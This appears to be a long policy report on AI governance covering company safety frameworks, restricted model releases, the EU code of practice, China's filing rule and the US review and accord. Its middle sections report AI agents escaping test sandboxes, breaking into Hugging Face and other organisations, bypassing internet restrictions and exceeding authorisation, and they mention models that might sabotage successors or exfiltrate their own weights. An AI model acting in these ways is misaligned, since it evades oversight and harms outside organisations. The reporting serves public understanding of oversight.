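Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for a review at other times and must approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped giving the complete report to all its regular staff and instead promised it to at least 200 people. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July, and some of the changes strengthened oversight while others loosened it.

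### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for every score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

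The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere in the group on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Finding the risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Measuring the risks and setting limits | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
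| Whole framework | 18 per cent | 54 per cent |

The gap is widest for decisions and checks, where companies can borrow practices from other industries and don't need new science. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, a role that only Anthropic described in detail.

The ceiling is lowest for measuring risks, which is consistent with Anthropic's trouble with its own tests. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", so an inspector could rarely show that a company had broken its promise. Several companies also measured their risk against that of their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

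The scores show what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and many of the scores required judgement. Their model of a good framework comes from an earlier paper led by one of the study's authors, and it compares the AI industry, which has a few years' practice, with industries that have decades of it. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore doesn't measure how safe the company is.

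The combined score of 54 per cent is harder for companies to dismiss, because at least one competitor has already adopted each practice behind it. Legislators can also use those practices as a starting list. Vague wording in the frameworks matters more now that California and New York have passed laws requiring them.

### Releases to chosen users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. It later extended the programme to about 150 more, in over fifteen countries.

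Anthropic chose the partners. In 2024 it planned to judge applicants for trusted access on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be. These tests are reasonable, but an organisation that Anthropic turned down had no right of appeal, whereas makers of generic medicines can sue for the samples they need. A hospital or a small software company outside the programme might need the model's help as much as a large company inside it.

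A larger group of partners can protect more software, but it also gives intruders more ways in. If each partner has a 1 per cent chance in a year of letting an outsider reach the model, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion among 50 partners is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 200 partners it is about 87 per cent. One group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on the first day. A regulator that allowed a release of this size should therefore expect intrusions and require the developer to detect them and close the accounts used quickly.

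OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. In September 2026 it began offering paying users a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers could use the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This gives the public most of the model's benefit, but unlike a release to partners alone, it depends on the filters working against everyone who signs up.

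OpenAI and Anthropic designed these limits themselves, but the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its launch. The model was unavailable for about 18 days. Anthropic had already decided that the model was fit to release, and its framework did not require the suspension. The order shows that a government can withdraw a model quickly even without a general licensing law for AI.

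### Incidents during testing, and the pauses that followed

The grid for Picklock listed the people who might misuse a model. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, caused harm when no one outside the company that developed them was using them. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

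Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A ban on public release would not have prevented these breaches, because the companies were testing the models themselves. A regulator would have needed rules for the tests, such as checks that the network was closed and a duty to report failures.

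The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's framework covered part of this problem by adding the danger that a model with wide access inside a company might sabotage later models or the evidence about their safety. But Anthropic promised mainly to describe its monitoring and the level of risk in its reports, and a report written after a test doesn't stop an agent from getting through a weak barrier during the test.

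Both companies then paused some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted hacking evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did so six months after dropping its general promise to pause, which supports its claim that it could still stop without one. However, these pauses were short, covered only particular kinds of work and followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year because a test suggested danger.

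OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. This time it stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI itself will decide when to resume training, which it said it would do once it was confident in additional safeguards.

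OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The decision kept the model from customers, but OpenAI still had the weights, so its network security and the rules for its staff mattered as much as before.

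## The European Union's code of practice and China's filing rule

In Europe, a public authority can now order an AI company to withdraw a dangerous model, even if the company's own framework allows its release. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary code describes one way to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. China imposed a compulsory check on public AI services three years earlier, after almost no voluntary stage, but mainly to address a different danger.

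### A voluntary code attached to a law

The act's strictest duties for model developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, give it adequate security and report serious incidents. The article does not specify which attackers "adequate" security should stop.

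The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the work for nine months and took comments from companies, civil society and researchers. Companies did not vote on the text, whereas they do vote on NERC's standards for the American power grid.

Signing the code is optional. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

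The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, or until 2027 for models already on the market (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). Compliance was therefore more or less voluntary until a known date. Companies could not use this period to prevent a law, because the law had already passed.

### What a signatory promises

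A signatory with a systemic-risk model first writes a safety framework, much like the ones that AI companies already publish. The framework must define measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, describe the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier. It must be ready at least two weeks before release, and the company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company reviews the framework at least once a year.

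Under the code, the company may then develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must reduce the risks and assess the model again, and if necessary hold back, restrict or recall it. As an example of a safeguard, the code suggests starting with vetted users, widening access as evidence comes in, and keeping the weights private at first. It doesn't tie any tier to a particular degree of deployment, so a company that sets lenient tiers can release a good deal.

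By the time the model goes on sale, the company must also have given the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, how it made that decision, and what would make its reasoning fail. The developer of Picklock, the hypothetical hacking model, might argue that the risk is acceptable because expert testers could not get working attacks past the filters. If someone then got a working attack past them in an afternoon, the developer would have to update the report. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, so officials don't have to rely on a summary score.

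The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and a company can release its model while officials are still reading it. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter version immediately. The AI Office can recall a model after release, but this system of disclosure is considerably weaker than the approval a drug company needs from the FDA.

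The code also helps outside researchers. After release, a signatory must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards. It usually can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The company selects the evaluators but must publish its criteria, which makes it harder to use security as an excuse for excluding critics.

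The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

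The deadlines run from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore learn too late for the deadlines to be of much use.

### Which attacker the company must stop

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. Earlier drafts reportedly set the minimum at RAND's SL3, a security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The final text keeps roughly the same attackers but drops SL3. Signatories only have to explain how far their measures match relevant standards or guidance, and the text gives RAND's report as an example.

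The change matters because "non-state" covers both the amateur of SL1 and the criminal group of SL3. The company must consider the model's abilities when it chooses which attackers to defend against, and it must follow the code's list of security measures or find equivalents. But two signatories with equally dangerous models could still choose to defend against quite different attackers. The code doesn't name states, although a company that expected states to attack, as the developer of Picklock certainly should, would have to include them.

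The code's broad definition of insiders covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies hired as staff, and AI models that copy their own weights out of the company. Anthropic signed the code, so its Security Goal for Europe should cover the employees its own ASL-3 standard left out.

The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But whenever a developer anywhere in the world openly releases a stronger model, other companies no longer have to guard their weaker ones. It is also unclear whether a model counts as less capable if it is worse than the open one at most things but better at hacking.

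### Who signed

The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign, and no large Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which it supported, and considered the copyright rules an overreach. The code's release limits and security requirements are all in the safety chapter, so xAI's partial signature makes little difference to them.

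Meta's complaint has some substance, because the code applies to a model's whole life, including development and internal use, and lawyers disagree about how much of that the act covers. But the code gives companies a lot of room to choose their own tiers and methods and to decide which attackers to defend against. A company that refuses the code must still satisfy Article 55, without knowing exactly what officials will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Officials will probably compare a company's practices with the code even if it hasn't signed.

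### The Commission's powers

Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce the risks. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September 2026 that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

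Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, each sell a public version of Picklock in the EU, and that it counts as a model with systemic risk. Each company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. Only Alder has signed the code.

| | Alder (signed) | Birch (did not sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Completes a framework and judges the risk against its own tiers | Tests the model and reduces the risk by methods it can defend |
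| At release | Gives the AI Office a model report | Needs other evidence that it meets Article 55 |
| After criminals use Picklock to break into a company | Reports within five days and updates the model report | Reports without undue delay |
| If officials find the risk too high | Faces orders to reduce the risk, a restriction or recall, and a fine of up to €300 million | Faces the same |

The main difference is how quickly officials can find out what went wrong. They already have Alder's explanation of why Picklock was safe, and can check whether Alder did what it promised. With Birch, they may have to ask for documents first, then argue about whether its methods were good enough. This could give Birch some time, but would also mean more questions and higher legal bills. Alder might pay a smaller fine, because the act tells the Commission to take commitments under the code into account.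 But Alder's model could still be recalled even if Alder followed the code exactly.

The fine may not change either company's decision. Three per cent of a year's sales is about eleven days of sales. If reaching SL4 would delay Picklock by six months, a company that depended on it might prefer to release it on time and pay the fine. A recall would cost far more, so it is probably the stronger deterrent, unless the company has already put the weights online.

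### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned safety and others copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

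On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins by their agents, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, which is when a reporting deadline is least useful.

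Both companies replied on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had not announced a breach or a fine.

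That is not slow for the first case under a new law, but it is slow compared with AI development. In the same four months, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved the planned release of its successor. The US Commerce Department took only days to have Claude Fable 5 suspended. But the Commission has to build a case that will survive in court, and the companies it is questioning can afford good lawyers.

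The case also depends on a disputed point of law. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that the act covers the summer's incidents, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute its scope. A Commission official thinks the act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another argument, that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

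If the companies win this argument, internal deployment could largely fall outside the act. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have promised, as signatories, to manage risks during development. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the act, so a promise that goes further than the act would be hard to enforce. The Commission would have even less power over a company that never sold its most dangerous model in Europe.

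### Too many models, too few officials

The experts who led work on the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the number could grow. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when the act was adopted, but some estimates suggested that hundreds would within a few years.

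The Commission can raise the threshold or let developers show that their models don't belong above it. Otherwise, reports about ordinary models will take up time that officials need for the dangerous ones. The experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring. They also recommended updating the code about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Two years seems rather long, given that NIH revised its DNA rules quarterly for a much more stable technology.

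### China's filing rule

China's government regulated generative AI without first having companies try out a code. Its interim measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the launch of ChatGPT. A company that wants to offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this filing has worked much like a licence. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of that August, after receiving approval.

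The Chinese government could move quickly partly because it could build on an existing regulatory system. It had controlled online content for years, and since 2022 it had required some companies to file the algorithms that recommend news and videos. Britain had similarly relied on an existing system to regulate genetic engineering. Chinese officials also had a fairly clear idea of what they wanted to prevent, whereas nobody in 2023 could say with much confidence when a model would become useful to someone making a biological weapon.

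The assessment mostly covers what a service produces. Under technical requirements published in February 2024, companies had to test their models on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent of them. Unacceptable answers included those that undermined the state or discriminated against people. A model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions is a good idea because it stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

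These pass marks are reasonable for offensive or politically forbidden text, where one bad answer does limited damage. They would be far too low for Picklock. If a model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a request 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The test also does not measure how well the company guards the weights.

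The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore use Picklock internally, and probably share it with a few chosen partners, without filing anything. The exemption makes sense for a government concerned with what the public reads, but it also exempts the models that may be most dangerous.

China has since added compulsory rules on labelling AI-generated content and on chatbots that imitate people (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*). An industry alliance has organised a separate safety commitment for Chinese companies to sign. So China skipped the voluntary stage for content, but it still relies partly on company promises for the dangers that the European code was written to address.

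### Rules in 24 countries

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the comparison for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Their team assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. The table shows how many countries had relatively stable arrangements for some of the tasks a regulator would need to perform.

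| Task | Countries, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring for signs of risk | 16 |
| Disclosure and records of safety commitments | 10 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling deployment and reducing risks | 5 |

Governments are much better prepared to write standards than to control how companies deploy their models. This is largely to be expected, since an official can draft a standard with a few experts, while controlling deployment requires legal powers, technical staff and access to companies. Richer countries scored better overall, but countries with similar total scores differed considerably in what they could do.

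The scores measure what governments have made public, so a country with a good but secret testing programme could score badly. The information also stops four weeks after the Commission's powers began, too early to show how it used them. Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which are subject to some of the rules covered, were among the contributors to the comparison. The comparison also warns against reading its results as a ranking. Still, the count of five countries would have to be far too low for the true number to be a majority. A developer that withdrew Picklock from the EU could offer it in many places where no regulator is ready to stop it.

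## The United States' voluntary federal review of new models

The US government reviews new AI models mainly by agreement with their developers, under rules it has kept from the public, whereas the European Commission enforces a published law. An executive order set up the US review in June 2026, and six companies added a page of safety promises in September. Neither the order nor the promises let officials stop a release, and when officials wanted to stop one in June, they used export controls.

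### Testing by agreement

The arrangement began in August 2024, when the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jackson (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could stop sending models without breaking the law.

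The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

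Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI can also test models in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies. But it can't order anyone to act on what it finds. If its testers found that Picklock, the hypothetical hacking model, could shut down a hospital, they could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer could still release it.

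### An "FDA for AI", or only a first look

By the spring of 2026, some models could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies this as the reason an administration hostile to AI regulation changed course. The strongest option open to officials was in effect an "FDA for AI", under which developers would need the government's consent to release a model.

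An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a report that some officials instead wanted to give the government first access to new models but no power to block them.

In May Trump abandoned a draft order that gave the government 90 days to review each model. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes this to concern that the order could make American AI less competitive. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and let developers choose whether to take part. The details of the draft come from press reports and law firms' summaries rather than an official text.

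The difference between a 90-day review and a 30-day one is large because AI companies replace their models often. If a company launches a new model every four months, a 90-day review would take up about three-quarters of the time before the next launch, and a 30-day review about a quarter.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that even under the weaker version, officials could use their say over who gets early access against companies that had quarrelled with the administration. Anthropic was already one of those companies. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was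 suing.

Even so, Anthropic's chief executive published an open letter in June calling for more regulation to block unsafe releases, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). A law with published criteria would restrict developers, but it could still appeal to them because it would also restrict officials who had a grudge against one of them.

### How the order works

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework. The leading agencies were the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence.

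The order's benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability. The agencies use it to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, it would miss a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was very poor at finding software flaws. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

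Under the framework, a developer can ask the government, while a model is still under development, whether the model will be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order's wording puts this review before even a limited release, though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release.

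The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure, and under another part of the order, officials should help organisations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get such tools. Choosing partners jointly could improve on Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, in which the company chose them. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so rejected organisations still couldn't appeal.

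Suppose Picklock's developer plans to give the model to forty partners on 1 October. It could give the government access on 1 September. If the government's testers find on 20 September that Picklock can break into a widely used payment system, they can ask the developer to wait, or propose that the company behind the payment system become a partner and repair the flaw first. If the developer refuses, the release goes ahead on 1 October. The voluntary review is weaker than a compulsory waiting period because the developer could also have skipped it altogether.

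The order rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It requires cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for the government's access to a developer's model, but sets no security requirements for the developer's own copy.

### Export controls as a substitute for a veto

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led to the suspension of Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or another new model, Mythos 5, or to let any foreigner use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards.

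Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone. The letter was formally a licensing requirement, but it had the effect of a recall.

On 26 June a second letter let certain partners use Mythos 5. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group and had given officials the group's names. The Commerce Department later withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands.

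The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that at least its sponsors thought existing law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the courts may never settle the question now that the controls are gone.

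Still, every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *License To Model* describes the June framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls, and the other Mondaq article says taking part may be close to mandatory in practice. In the example of Alder and Birch, the two invented AI companies, a credible threat was enough to make both hold back. But the government never published a standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, so other companies can't be sure how to avoid the same treatment. They may conclude that the safest course is to stay on good terms with the White House, which wouldn't necessarily make their models safe.

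### A rulebook kept from the public

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, an official told Axios. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the final version to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies that want to follow the rules are partly relying on memory.

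The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". However, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered.

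Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the August meeting, has the fullest account. The table separates the attendees' reports from the text of the order.

| Question | What the order establishes | What unnamed sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
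| When does the review happen? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Companies should send models that are nearly ready for release |
| Who runs it? | The NSA's director designates the models | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge |
| How does the government protect a model? | The framework must cover security, insiders and secrecy | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use the model |
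| Are open-weight models covered? | The order doesn't separate open models from closed ones | No, and the framework doesn't restrict them after release |

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thinks the framework's limits on employees apply to the developer's own staff, who could use a model less while the government reviewed it. If so, the framework restricts internal deployment for up to a month, which few rules anywhere do. But the reported wording is short and might refer to government employees.

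The definition of a covered model was no clearer a month later. One person told Axios, in a 9 September report also titled *Scoop* (2026), that the government was more or less relying on companies to know when they had made a frontier model. The report also found that the final framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by models before their release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

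Nobody appears to have publicly named a model that went through the finished framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists several that the government dealt with beforehand: Mythos 5, Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. Officials worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 before its launch on 9 July, and Google said it had shared 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate for the first full review, since OpenAI began releasing it a month after the agencies finished the framework, but this is a guess.

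### What secrecy does to everyone else

A small developer that wasn't at the August briefing can't tell whether its next model will be covered or what submitting it would involve. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry such companies won't take part in the review for this reason. That would be bad for the government too, because a small company may have fewer people checking its model than OpenAI does.

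Open-weight models, by contrast, are exempt from the review. According to Nolan, some of their developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others point out that the exemption spares these developers a review and could help them catch up. Both could be right, since a bank might insist on a reviewed model while a start-up would take whichever was cheaper. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework's text published.

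Chinese open-weight models are outside the framework as well. One source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that companies take part because they want the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models. This change might bring in Meta or Nvidia, but a voluntary review would still not reach Chinese developers.

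America's allies don't know whether their governments can become trusted partners. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Conner says the framework might even stop developers from sharing models with any foreign government. Britain would lose most from that, because its AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests on American models.

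The NSA has some reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign agencies would learn which attacks worried it. But officials could publish the threshold without the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that export rules for encryption did this for decades. The government published the key lengths that triggered a review, so companies could check their own products, but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public measure of computing or capability for AI.

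De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she wants published thresholds and fixed deadlines so that the result depends less on a company's relationship with officials. This is a good proposal, though any such measure would need frequent updates.

Critics who otherwise disagree about regulation dislike the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only technology companies have read it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills that would create formal oversight, wants a civilian agency in charge instead of the national security agencies.

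### The accord of 29 September

The next step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public but even less demanding. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had, however, agreed to CAISI's testing in May.

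The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use, and should keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the problems get fixed.

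Suppose one of Alder's AI agents breaks out of a test and into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The first layer should have stopped it. The internal team would find out why the alarm didn't go off, the auditor would test the repair, and the board's committee would press the managers if they tried to spend too little on it. This arrangement is better than NERC's early audits of the power grid, which let companies ignore the problems auditors found.

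But each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method. Alder and Birch could both pass their audits while taking very different amounts of care. None of the four layers requires a company to show the results to the government or the public. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards, which could solve part of the problem if they produce specific ones.

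There is no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a statement is unusual in a voluntary agreement, and legislators could cite it if a signatory objects to a compulsory version.

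On 3 December the White House met the signatories and announced dates for their next steps, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). (The White House's list had SpaceX in place of xAI.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

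Setting dates helps, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But the auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check against, and the companies are responsible for those standards.

### Whether a broken pledge is deception

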